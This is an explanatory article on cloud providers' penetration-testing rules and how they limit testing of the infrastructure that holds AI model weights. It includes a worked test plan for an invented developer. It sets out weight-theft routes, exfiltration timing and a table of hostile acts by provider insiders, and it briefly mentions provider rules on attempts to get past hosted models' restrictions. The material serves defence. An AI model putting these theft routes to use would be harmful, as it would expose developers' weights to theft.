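# What cloud customers may not test: penetration-testing rules and the infrastructure that holds AI model weights

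## Where model weights sit in a rented cloud, and who controls each layer

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A finished language model consists of a very large set of these numbers and a comparatively small program that combines them with a user's text to produce an answer. Many of the companies that train the most capable models keep the weights on computers they rent in data centres owned by a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

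The usual way to test whether a system can keep thieves out is to hire someone to attack it. Cloud providers let customers attack the parts they rent, but restrict or forbid attacks on the underlying infrastructure and on the providers' own employees. A foreign intelligence service that wants the model weights will ignore these restrictions. How much the restrictions matter depends on where the weights are at each moment and who controls the equipment around them.

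Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nobody then monitors what the thief does with the model, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, with references to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

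Weights are also an unusually well-defined target. They are digital files, running to terabytes for frontier models, so their location and movement can be tracked. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* contrasts them with research know-how, which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### The path of one set of weights

A developer that has just trained a model on rented machines and wants to offer it to the public goes through roughly the following steps, though product names differ between providers.

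The training program writes the weights to a storage service, which encrypts the files before putting them on disk. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS runs the infrastructure, operating system and storage platform for its storage service, S3, while the customer chooses the encryption options and sets the permissions. So the developer decides who may read the files, and the provider's software enforces the decision. A careless permission or a bug in the enforcement can let a thief in, but the developer is responsible for finding only the careless permission.

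Encrypting the weights reduces what must be kept secret from terabytes of data to a key a few dozen bytes long. The provider's key service holds a master key, usually inside tamper-resistant hardware. Commonly, the storage service encrypts each file with a separate key, then encrypts that key with the master key. When a server needs the weights, it presents its identity, and the provider's software checks that identity against rules the developer wrote. If the rules allow access, the key service decrypts the file key. These checks are part of the control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and grant access to customers' resources. Some developers also encrypt the files before uploading them, so that an intruder in the storage service finds only encrypted data, but the weights must still be decrypted to run the model.

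To run the model, the developer's program loads the decrypted weights into the memory of a GPU server, a machine with several processors suited to the arithmetic of AI models. The program usually works inside a virtual machine. The hypervisor is the software beneath it that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps them apart. Whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the virtual machines' memory. Confidential computing, a set of processor features, is the main attempt to shut the cloud operator out of this memory. The firmware is a lower layer, built into the circuit boards, that starts before any other program and can undermine whatever loads after it. Some providers rent out the entire physical machine without a hypervisor, an arrangement called "bare metal". The developer then has one fewer layer to worry about, though the provider normally keeps control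 of the building and the network through which it manages the machine.

The last stage is serving, in which users send text over the internet and get text back while the weights stay in the servers' memory. In the simplest case, the developer's own software answers the users. Many businesses instead reach a model through the cloud provider's catalogue. The provider then also runs the service between the user and the model, so the developer's own accounts no longer cover the whole path. *Anthropic and Amazon expand collaboration for up to 5 gigawatts of new compute* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that over 100,000 customers run Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic also sells Claude through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry.

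A popular model sits in the memory of many servers at once. RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect its models: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs. RAND's list of 38 routes of attack includes extra copies of sensitive data with weaker protection. Each copy has its own path, perhaps at a different provider.

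The table lists the layers along the path. "Tenancy" means the accounts, virtual machines, storage and settings that one customer controls. Everything else in the table is a provider layer.

| Layer | Its part in the path | Who controls it | Whose permission a test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Houses the disks and servers | Provider, or a landlord or operator working for it | Provider, and any landlord |
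| Hardware and firmware | Hold the weights on disk and in memory | Provider; chip and board makers write much of the firmware | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Separates the developer's virtual machine from other customers' | Provider | Provider |
| Control plane | Checks identities, unlocks keys, starts machines | Provider runs it; the customer writes its own access rules | Provider for the system, customer for its own rules |
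| Provider's staff | Repair the machines and administer the layers above | Provider | Provider |
| Tenancy | Holds the files, loads the weights, answers users | Customer | Customer, within the provider's terms |

### Shared responsibility, and why permission matters

AWS calls this split "shared responsibility": AWS handles security "of" the cloud, and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. For a plain virtual machine, AWS looks after everything from the physical security of the site up to the host operating system and virtualisation layer. The customer patches the operating system inside the virtual machine, secures its applications and configures the firewall. For a ready-made service such as S3, AWS handles more of the layers, and the customer is responsible only for its data, encryption choices and permissions.

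The split divides security work between the provider and the customer, but if a flaw in the provider's hypervisor exposes the weights, the developer has still lost them. The split also determines what evidence the customer can get. AWS counts physical and environmental controls among those that a customer "fully inherits", and it refers customers to its own compliance documents to check them. A developer can test its own side by attacking it, but must rely mostly on documents for the provider's side.

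Breaking into a computer can take the same keystrokes with or without the owner's consent, but its legality under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act depends on whether the access was authorised. People can consent only to access they have the authority to grant. A developer can invite a security firm to attack its virtual machines, but not to break out of them into the hypervisor, which belongs to the provider and may be running other customers' machines at the same time.

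The provider can consent to attacks on its own layers, and large providers employ people to carry them out. A layer closed to customers may therefore be very well tested. But the customer cannot order the test or choose the attacker, and it learns the result only if the provider shares it.

Authorised attacks take several forms. A penetration test attacks a defined set of systems, such as the storage permissions and key rules around a set of weights, to find weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. A red team pursues a goal, such as getting a copy of the weights out, by any route its rules of engagement allow. These rules are the written limits on what the testers may do, and they may or may not permit deceiving employees or entering a building. In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with access that an attacker is supposed to have gained already, such as a research engineer's laptop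 and password, and see how far they get.

### Which attacker the defence has to stop

Calling a system "secure" means little without naming the attacker. RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a class of attacker, and much of the field now uses these terms. RAND based the levels on written sources and interviews with about thirty experts. For each level, the report lists the minimum measures a system should have, some of which are tests.

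| Level | Attacker it should stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Mandatory external reviews; programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing, including of physical access; a well-funded, elite external red team with access to design and code |
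| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Red-teaming of the weight interfaces and of physical security; repeated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for crucial unknown vulnerabilities |

RAND worded the levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. The levels account for insiders only from SL3 up, so a developer that truthfully reports SL2 has made no claim about stopping a dishonest employee. The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply near the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement.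 RAND offered its lists of measures for information and declined to call them a standard.

RAND's physical-security entry for SL1 is "Data centers of cloud providers", and RAND noted that organisations gain a good deal of protection just by using one. The SL3 list includes penetration tests of the facility, which a tenant cannot order in a building it does not run. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and it warned that data centres might need a different layout. So the stronger the attacker, the more the defence depends on layers the provider controls.

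In mid-2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for AI data centres. One speaker guessed, in the talk *Security* at the research organisation FAR.AI, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but stressed that no public statement confirms this.

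### Who hosts which developer

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it filed a prospectus in 2026 to sell shares to the public. In its April announcement with Amazon, Anthropic named AWS as its "primary training and cloud provider" and said it used over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Earlier that month, it had agreed with Google and the chip company Broadcom on several gigawatts of Google's own AI processors, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). According to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic has committed $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

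Smaller hosts follow, including Fluidstack ($50 billion) and Lambda ($41.3 billion), two of the newer companies known as "neoclouds". In August 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a six-year contract with Volta, which had only just launched. A company that young can hardly have a security record for a customer to examine.

Several of these hosts compete with Anthropic. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI as well as the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and build rival ones, and Anthropic warned investors that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*). Anthropic was warning about commercial risk, not theft, but the warning is still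 a reason to care about the layers that the provider's staff can reach.

*Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026), drawing on reporting by Fortune, describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners supply the site and power and run the data centre while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The Indian Express adds that Anthropic helps design some of the sites and buys chips directly from their makers. The plan gives Anthropic more control over the hardware, while others still control the building and its technicians. These accounts do not establish who administers the firmware at such a site, or whether Anthropic may conduct penetration tests there.

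OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so most of what outsiders know comes from its suppliers. According to Oracle, OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the campus in Abilene, Texas (reported by UA.News, *Oracle says contract with OpenAI is fully funded*, November 2026). Named frontier models are rarely linked to named sites, and this link shows only that the weights were once in Abilene, not where they are now. A private tally, and so a weaker source, lists about $300 billion of OpenAI commitments to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft (AIStockWire, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI Compute Contracts*). CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out GPU servers, put its own contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion in September 2025. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI reportedly leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher,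 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*) and contracted for 457 megawatts from the small cloud company TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can afford to build their own data centres. A company that keeps its models in its own buildings can authorise attacks on every layer it owns. But even these companies rent some capacity. AIStockWire counts $70.9 billion of signed contracts with Microsoft as the buyer and $65.2 billion with Meta, though it is unclear from these figures whether any of the rented machines hold sensitive weights.

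Contract size is generally a poor guide to where the weights sit. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic pools its computing power across four families of chips and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and serving. The hosts can also change quickly. CNA reported that Anthropic could cancel most of its SpaceX arrangement on 90 days' notice. A tester who wants to know whose rules apply to a given copy of the weights has to ask the developer for a current list showing each copy's host, machine type and key holder.

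## What AWS, Microsoft and Google let a customer test

AWS, Microsoft and Google all publish testing rules, so a developer that knows who hosts each copy of its weights can look up what that host allows. All three let a customer attack the machines and applications it rents without asking first, but forbid it to attack the provider's own systems or disturb other customers. Their rules differ on actions near the boundary between the customer's systems and the provider's, such as attacking a hosted AI model or breaking out of a container (a lightweight package that isolates one program from others on the same machine). A developer with weights to protect would want to try several of these.

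### AWS

In its summary of the rules, as of 24 August 2026, AWS told customers that they needed no approval for penetration tests "against or from" resources in their own accounts. It also told them that they could not assess "AWS services themselves" or AWS infrastructure outside their own account.

AWS bans customers from testing its services, so a developer that keeps its weights in S3 may test the permissions it has written but not the software that enforces them. The hypervisor is also off-limits because it is part of the service AWS sells, even though it runs beneath the developer's own virtual machine. A tester who accidentally finds a flaw in an AWS service must contact AWS Security immediately.

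The freedom to test without approval is also narrower than the summary suggests, because AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, as of 8 September 2026, limits it to "listed services". The list had eight entries in a copy of AWS's *Penetration Testing* archived in March 2022. Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, reproduced a version with fourteen in *What Is AWS Penetration Testing*, as of March 2026. The entries include EC2, which rents out virtual machines, as well as databases, container services and Lambda, which runs a customer's code without the customer managing a server.

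Cobalt's list omits two AI services, Bedrock (AWS's model catalogue) and SageMaker (its service for building, training and running models), as well as AWS's encryption-key service. If the list is accurate, a developer can attack its own GPU servers on EC2 as freely as any other virtual machine, but a customer should ask AWS before attacking a model on Bedrock. The list is second-hand, so a tester should check AWS's own page on the day of the test.

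A white paper from Cobalt adds applications hosted on S3 to the permitted list, but reports that AWS strictly prohibits targeting S3 "buckets", the named stores in which customers keep their files. Yet Cobalt also describes S3 permissions, encryption and logging as part of a normal AWS test. This most likely means that a developer may inspect a bucket's settings and try them out with its own accounts, but may not attack the bucket itself. Since the bucket may hold the weights, a tester should get AWS's answer in writing.

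A service that is missing from the list may still be open to testing on request. *AWS Penetration Testing Guide* (Arafat, 2025, updated November 2026) advises testers to ask AWS Support or their account representative. But some AWS teams refuse outright. Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, does not support customer security tests because of the "inherent risk of damage" (AWS, *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer*, August 2026). AWS says the Connect team does its own rigorous, regular testing, and that customers with security requirements can ask their account team for help. Connect has no bearing on model weights, but it shows that a service closed to customer testing can still be tested regularly by its provider.

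An ordinary penetration test needs no paperwork, but an exercise that imitates a real intruder does. AWS asks customers to submit a "Simulated Event" form before red-team exercises, simulated phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running harmful software) and malware tests. The form must describe the plan, its risks and the outcomes the customer wants. Cobalt reports that AWS also requires approval for any test that involves command and control (remote control of a machine the attacker has broken into). Someone stealing weights over the internet would almost certainly use command and control, so a realistic rehearsal of the theft needs AWS's approval.

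Arafat puts the notice period at two weeks or more for covert red-team, phishing and malware exercises. In its instructions for network stress tests, AWS asks for 14 business days, or nearly three weeks, so a careful tester would allow the longer period.

The form also limits what the exercise can show. In the 2022 version of its policy, AWS asked for the dates, accounts and assets involved. The developer can choose not to tell its own security staff, but AWS knows when and where to expect the attack, so the exercise reveals little about whether AWS would detect an unannounced one.

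On permitted services, AWS's 2022 policy allowed scanning, exploitation and deliberately malformed input, from outside or inside the virtual machine, with any tools the customer chose. Testers could crash a program if exploiting a flaw required it, but they could not flood a system with traffic. Customers who want to simulate a flood must hire an AWS partner company to run it, under AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy*. AWS applies the same general policy to GovCloud, its regions for US government workloads, where customers may test "certain services" (AWS's *Penetration Testing*, June 2026).

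### Microsoft

Microsoft has one set of rules, the Security Testing Rules of Engagement, for customers, the security firms they hire and independent researchers. As of 31 July 2026, they covered nearly everything Microsoft owns or manages online, apart from LinkedIn, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which have their own processes. Microsoft also publishes a shorter summary for Azure, its cloud.

Customers need no advance approval to test Azure resources they own. An outside firm needs explicit written authorisation from the owner. In the June 2026 copy of the summary, Microsoft tells the parties to record this authorisation in their service agreement before testing begins.

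AWS lists the services that customers may test, whereas Microsoft mainly lists prohibited activities. In its Azure summary, Microsoft tells red teams to treat that list as the controlling text. A red team working inside the owner's systems can therefore use any technique Microsoft has not prohibited, without filling in a form.

Microsoft also encourages some attacks that AWS closes to its customers:

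- Testers may open trial accounts of their own and try to cross from one into another.
- They may try to break out of "shared service containers", such as those behind Azure Websites and Azure Functions, provided they stop as soon as they succeed and report the flaw.
- They may try to get past the boundaries of an AI system, including the instructions its operator has given it.

Once a tester has shown that a flaw exists, Microsoft prohibits any further use of it. It specifically bans mapping internal networks, copying out secrets, running additional code and moving to other machines.

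If a tester breaks out of a container onto a machine that also runs other customers' programs, they may report the breakout, but they are not allowed to check whether the machine can reach a store of encryption keys, which a thief would try next. The developer learns that the container's isolation failed but not what an attacker could reach as a result, though Microsoft's own engineers can investigate that.

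Microsoft also bans phishing and other deception of its employees. Testers may not use anyone else's credentials, even leaked ones, such as a Microsoft engineer's password posted on a public website. A hostile intelligence service would surely try that password.

Microsoft's ban on phishing also covers using its services to deceive "others", but Microsoft does not explain whether that includes a developer's own staff when the developer has ordered the exercise. A red team that planned to start with a deceptive email sent from Azure should ask Microsoft or send the email some other way.

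Microsoft bans taking data without permission, and its examples include extracting model weights, training data, training code and customer documents. A developer that tries to steal its own weights from its own tenancy does not breach this ban, because it has permission. Customers using a model that Microsoft serves through Foundry, its model catalogue, may not try to extract that model's weights. The company that made the model could consent to an attempt, but if Microsoft owns the machines serving it, the testers would also need Microsoft's consent.

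Microsoft does not mention the hypervisor in these rules, but the cautious reading is that a tester needs Microsoft's permission before trying to escape into it from a virtual machine. The rules prohibit compromising property without the owner's written consent, and they require all encouraged testing to stay within the tester's own tenancy or assets they have authorisation to test. A tester could argue that escaping from a virtual machine resembles breaking out of a container, which Microsoft encourages, but its examples of containers are Azure Websites and Azure Functions.

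### Google Cloud

Google's published rules are much shorter. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, as of 27 June 2026, does not require customers to contact Google before a penetration test of their own cloud infrastructure. They must make sure that the test affects only their own "projects" (Google's name for a customer's separate workspaces), report any flaw through Google's reward programme, and follow the terms of service and the acceptable use policy. The FAQ is dated and still uses the name G Suite, which Google replaced in 2020, so the acceptable use policy is the safer guide where the two seem to conflict.

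In that policy, as of 15 October 2026, Google Cloud prohibits customers from using its services to gain unauthorised access to the services or the equipment behind them. Customers may not circumvent any aspect of the services or equipment. They also may not "test or reverse-engineer the Services" to find vulnerabilities, "except as expressly permitted in the Agreement".

The FAQ's permission and this ban are consistent if "your infrastructure" means what the customer has built and "the Services" means what Google runs. On that reading, a developer may attack its own virtual machine but not the hypervisor, the storage software or the key service, and AWS has similar limits. Microsoft encourages customers to attempt container breakouts, but Google's policy has no similar provision.

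The exception depends on the "Agreement", which is the customer's own contract with Google. A large developer may have negotiated testing rights that Google does not offer everyone. Someone who has not seen the contract cannot tell, so the published policy is not enough to determine what Anthropic, for example, may test at Google. A developer that claims such rights can support the claim by showing the clause.

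The same sentence in the policy bars testing the services to "evade filtering capabilities". This appears to cover trying to persuade a model hosted by Google to ignore its safety restrictions, a practice Microsoft encourages on its own systems.

Google also lists phishing and distributing viruses among the prohibited uses. Neither the FAQ nor the policy has a form like AWS's, so they don't make clear how a red team would get consent for an exercise that involves phishing or viruses.

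### Planned actions under the three sets of rules

In the table, "forbidden" means forbidden to a customer without special permission, which providers sometimes grant. All three also run programmes, with different conditions, for outside researchers who report flaws. AWS, for instance, treats good-faith research into its services as authorised, although it bars customers from assessing those services.

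| Planned action | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan or exploit one's own virtual machine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Check who can read one's own stored weights | Allowed up to a point: settings yes, attacks on buckets reportedly no | Allowed | Allowed |
| Run a covert red-team exercise on one's own systems | Allowed up to a point: form in advance | Allowed up to a point: no prohibited techniques | Allowed up to a point: no phishing or spreading of malware |
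| Phish one's own staff from the provider's machines | Allowed up to a point: form in advance | Unclear: may not phish "others" | Unclear: phishing banned, no rule for exercises by consent |
| Get past the restrictions on a model the provider hosts | Unclear: Bedrock reportedly not listed, so ask first | Allowed | Forbidden unless the contract permits it |
| Exploit the service to cross between two accounts the tester owns | Forbidden | Allowed up to a point: stop and report | Forbidden unless the contract permits it |
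| Break out of a shared container service | Forbidden | Allowed up to a point: stop and report | Forbidden unless the contract permits it |
| Escape from one's virtual machine into the hypervisor | Forbidden | Unclear: not mentioned, so ask first | Forbidden unless the contract permits it |
| Explore the provider's network after breaking out | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Use a provider employee's leaked password | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
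| Phish an engineer at the provider | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden through Google's services; otherwise not mentioned |
| Enter the provider's data centre | Forbidden | Not mentioned; needs the owner's written consent | Not mentioned |

A tester still needs permission for actions the provider does not mention. Google's acceptable use policy covers how customers use its services, so it has no rule about climbing a data centre's fence. Laws on trespass and unauthorised access to computers still apply.

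Microsoft is the most permissive of the three about attacks on shared services. This counts slightly in its favour, since outsiders can look for flaws there and report them. But it is not by itself a reason to move weights to Azure, because a provider that allows such testing may have more or fewer flaws than one that does not.

These answers do not apply to other hosts. A developer that keeps weights on machines from Oracle, CoreWeave or one of the newer cloud companies has to read that company's terms and its own contract.

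### How the providers dropped advance approval

The rules used to require more paperwork. AWS once explained on its blog that a customer's penetration test would normally breach its acceptable use policy, because such tests are "often indistinguishable from real attacks". It set up an approval procedure so that it would not respond to a test as if it were a real attack. According to AWS (2016), the customer signed in to the root account, which has complete control of everything the customer rents, and filled in a request form. AWS promised to follow up within two business days.

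Microsoft dropped pre-approval for Azure on 15 June 2017. An archived copy of AWS's policy shows that by 8 March 2019 AWS had opened eight services to testing without approval, "effective immediately". The testing firm Rhino Security Labs also dates the change to early 2019, in a note on *AWS Penetration Testing Form*, its guide to the old form. At first, AWS asked testers to keep their scans below 1 gigabit or 10,000 requests per second, and recommended leaving out its four smallest types of virtual machine, which a scan might disrupt.

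The reform removed the form for ordinary tests, so customers can now look for their own mistakes with much less delay, but it gave them no more freedom to look for the provider's. In the 2019 policy, AWS barred customers from assessing its infrastructure and "the AWS services themselves". It kept that ban in the 2022 copy and, with slightly different wording, in the summary of August 2026. The list of permitted services grew from eight entries to about fourteen over the same period, but for each new entry the customer may still attack only what it has built there.

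### What breaking the rules can cost

All three companies can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Google Cloud may suspend or terminate the services involved. Microsoft may suspend or terminate the account, or take legal action. If AWS concludes that someone's research was not in good faith, it may isolate the offending machines, suspend or close the account, go to court or refer the matter to the police. AWS also warns of suspension and possible criminal prosecution for unapproved load tests on Amazon Connect.

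If a developer tests from the account that serves its model, a suspension could take the product offline. A provider is unlikely to suspend one of its largest customers, but a start-up with one account and a small bill has much less protection. It would be sensible for either to keep the test environment in a separate account, though the provider could act against both accounts.

AWS states that permission from a customer cannot extend beyond that customer's accounts and resources, so a developer's letter of authorisation does not protect a testing firm that attacks the hypervisor.

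In its 2022 policy, AWS made customers responsible for any damage their testing caused to AWS or its other customers. It also held companies that resell AWS services responsible for their customers' tests.

Microsoft reserves the right to interrupt any attack in progress, even a valid one, and its automatic abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests. It advises testers to keep their authorisation documents at hand and send them in reply to any notice. Google says its algorithms may, in rare cases, mistake a customer's deliberate activity for a break-in, and promises to answer appeals within two business days. Testers on a fixed schedule should allow for that delay.

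### The reason the providers give

The providers mostly cite the harm a test could do to other customers as the reason for their limits. In its 2022 policy, AWS described its aim as "protecting other AWS customers" and maintaining its service quality. Microsoft prohibits anything that adversely affects its services for other users. Google asks testers to make sure they affect only their own projects and "not other customers' applications".

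Cloud providers have a good reason to bar customers from testing the hypervisor of a shared machine. A failed attempt to exploit the hypervisor can crash the physical machine and every virtual machine on it, and a successful one can let the tester read other customers' data. Those customers never agreed to the test, and the developer that ordered it cannot agree on their behalf.

The reason is weaker for a developer that rents whole physical machines, or an entire campus. If no other customer shares the hardware, an attack on its firmware cannot crash a neighbour's service. The control plane and the network through which the provider manages the machines may still serve many customers, and a tester who reached them could do wide damage. A provider could in principle allow attacks on the firmware of dedicated machines while keeping the management network closed, but none of the three makes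 that distinction in its published testing rules. AWS bars assessments of its services whether the customer rents part of one server or thousands of whole ones.

Harm to other customers also does not fully explain the ban on phishing employees. A deceptive email does not crash a server, but it might give the tester an engineer's access to many customers' systems, and the engineer has not agreed to take part either. A provider that runs the exercise itself can deal with both problems, because it can choose which accounts the testers may use and stop them at any point. When a customer runs it, the provider has neither form of control unless the two have agreed on it beforehand.

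## Testing the customer's own part, and where the test must stop

Within its provider's rules, a developer can plan a test whose only goal is to copy the weights. A sensible order is to agree on the scope in writing, list everyone and everything that can read the weights, try the main routes to them, check what the developer's security staff noticed, fix the flaws, and repeat the test.

Larkfield, an invented developer, rents all its computers from AWS. Its model weights take up 2 terabytes of S3 storage and are encrypted under a master key in AWS's key service. Forty virtual machines with GPUs load the weights and answer users. A build system keeps those machines up to date by assembling Larkfield's programs from source code and installing them.

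### Scope and permission

Larkfield's scope should first name "a complete copy of the weights, wherever they are" as the target, then list the accounts, machines and employees that the testers may attack to get it. If the scope started from a list of Larkfield's public websites instead, the testers might never reach the storage that holds the weights.

Account numbers make better boundaries than names or network addresses. Two companies can share a name, and a provider can reassign an address to another customer within a week of Larkfield releasing it. So on the day of the test, the testers confirm that every address still belongs to Larkfield.

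Someone with the power to bind the company signs the authorisation, which covers the dates, the techniques allowed, where copied data may go, and who can stop the exercise at any hour. Larkfield also sends AWS the Simulated Event form. AWS requires the same form for "capture the flag" events, in which players hunt for a planted secret.

The testers also need a rule for accidental access to data. Microsoft requires anyone who comes across data they have no rights to during a test to stop immediately, notify its security response centre, delete the data and acknowledge the access in their report. Larkfield would do well to put the same rule in its contract with the testers, naming AWS Security as the first contact.

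A successful test should not leave a copy of the real weights on a testing firm's laptop. Larkfield therefore has the testers copy a decoy to a storage account that Larkfield owns. The decoy is 2 terabytes of random numbers, with the same permissions as the real weights and an identically configured key. To show that they could also access the real files, the testers may read a few agreed kilobytes of them.

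Larkfield also has to decide which tests to run on its live systems and which to run on a replica. Testing a replica is safer for users, but a replica lacks the mistakes that accumulate in a live system, such as a permission that nobody removed when an engineer changed teams. Larkfield can review identities and permissions in the live accounts, since reading settings doesn't disrupt anyone, and use the replica for anything that might crash a server.

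### Everyone and everything that can read the weights

A thief needs both the encrypted files and the ability to use the key, so Larkfield records access to each separately. It also records who can change permissions or software, since they can give themselves any access they lack.

| Who or what | Reads the files | Uses the key | Changes permissions or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five engineers | Yes | Yes | No |
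| Two account administrators | No | No | Yes: can grant themselves both |
| Build system | No | No | Yes: installs the program that loads the weights |
| Forty GPU servers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nightly backup job | Yes | No | No |
| Outside evaluation firm | Yes, an older copy | Yes | No |
| AWS's staff and systems | Hold the encrypted files | Run the key service | Run the software that enforces permissions |

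If Larkfield searched only for accounts that can read and decrypt the files today, it would find the engineers, the servers and the evaluation firm. It would miss the administrators and the build system, even though a thief who took over any of them would be one or two steps from the weights.

The list can be useful before anyone attacks anything. Larkfield may find that the evaluation firm finished its work months ago, and delete the older copy and the firm's access the same afternoon. RAND recommended authorising fewer people to reach the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights. Standing access is access that an account has all the time, even when its owner doesn't need it.

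### Four routes, and where each one stops

To test the route through identities, Larkfield skips the phishing and gives the testers one engineer's laptop and password, and the testers try to get the weights as that engineer. Some developers require a second person to approve access. Anthropic included this "two-party authorization" in its ASL-3 protections, a set of security measures for its more capable models. If Larkfield has such a rule, the testers check whether the engineer can approve their own request from a second account, and whether an emergency procedure skips the approval.

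A real thief might instead ring AWS's support desk, pose as a Larkfield administrator and ask for a password reset. The testers may not do this, so Larkfield can ask AWS what checks its support staff make but cannot test them.

Whoever controls the build system can change the program that loads the weights so that it sends them elsewhere. The testers submit a change that only writes a marked line to a log, and see whether it reaches a GPU server without a colleague's approval. They do not test software that other organisations supply, such as AWS's ready-made machine images, the GPU maker's drivers, and the public registries from which programmers download shared packages. A malicious test package in a public registry would run on strangers' computers, so the testers use a private registry inside Larkfield's network.

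To test the key, the testers try to decrypt the decoy with every identity on the list and with several that should have no access. They also check whether anyone could loosen the key's rules without being noticed. They do not test the key service itself. Using Larkfield's own accounts on its own key looks like ordinary use, but the service is reportedly missing from AWS's list, so Larkfield should ask AWS to confirm this before the test.

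On the serving machines, the testers start with control of one program on one server, as if a user had found a flaw in the public service. They check whether that program can read the weight files, reach other servers or send data to the internet. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy. If Larkfield has built one, the testers try to copy the decoy through it in bulk.

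Suppose the testers gain control of the whole virtual machine. They can then read everything in its memory, including any weights loaded there, so the theft has succeeded without touching AWS's layers. If the virtual machine holds no weights, a real intruder might try to break into the hypervisor to reach a machine that does, but the testers must stop before attempting that.

### Whether anyone noticed in time

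Larkfield's security staff should not know the date of the test. Afterwards, the testers compare their log with the staff's, step by step. Microsoft encourages customers to test their own monitoring, for instance with EICAR files, harmless files that antivirus programs treat as malicious.

An alarm helps only if it goes off before the copying finishes. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, nearly two days at 100 megabits, and about eighteen days at 10 megabits. If Larkfield's staff need six hours to notice the theft and cut the connection, a thief with a 1-gigabit link will have finished. A thief held to 100 megabits will have 270 gigabytes, or 13.5% of the weights, which would normally be of little use.

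Anthropic slows thieves with what it calls egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. It designed its ASL-3 protections primarily against sophisticated non-state attackers, so having a limit does not show that it would hold against a state. The testers can measure Larkfield's limit by sending out the decoy and timing the transfer. They should try this from every machine that can read the weights, because if only thirty-nine of forty servers are limited, a thief could use the other one.

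A thief could copy the weights slowly enough to look like normal traffic, so Larkfield should also set an alarm on the total data leaving each machine over several weeks. A thief could also round the weights to fewer digits, which can cut their size by half or more at some cost in quality, so a limit that only just leaves enough time to react is too loose.

In the final report, the testers should record whether each attempt succeeded, failed or was stopped by the rules. They must not count a stopped attempt as a failed attack. After Larkfield makes repairs, the testers repeat the successful routes and try close variants, because an engineer who removes an excessive permission from one account may leave it on others.

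### Assuming that a provider administrator is hostile

Larkfield may not break into AWS, but it can assume that someone else has, or that an AWS administrator has decided to steal from it. Its security staff, the testers and someone who knows AWS's architecture well go through what the attacker might do, asking at each step what Larkfield would see and how much data the attacker could take. The answers below assume an ordinary setup without confidential computing.

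| Hostile act | What Larkfield would see | What could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the encrypted files from inside the storage service | Probably nothing | 2 terabytes that are useless without the key |
| Create an identity that can read the files and use the key | An entry in its activity log, unless the administrator can suppress it | All the weights |
| Misuse the key service from inside, then copy the files | Possibly nothing | All the weights |
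| Read a GPU server's memory through the hypervisor | Probably nothing, or a brief pause | All the weights loaded on that server |
| Carry a server out of the building | A machine failure | Encrypted files; memory normally empties when the power goes |

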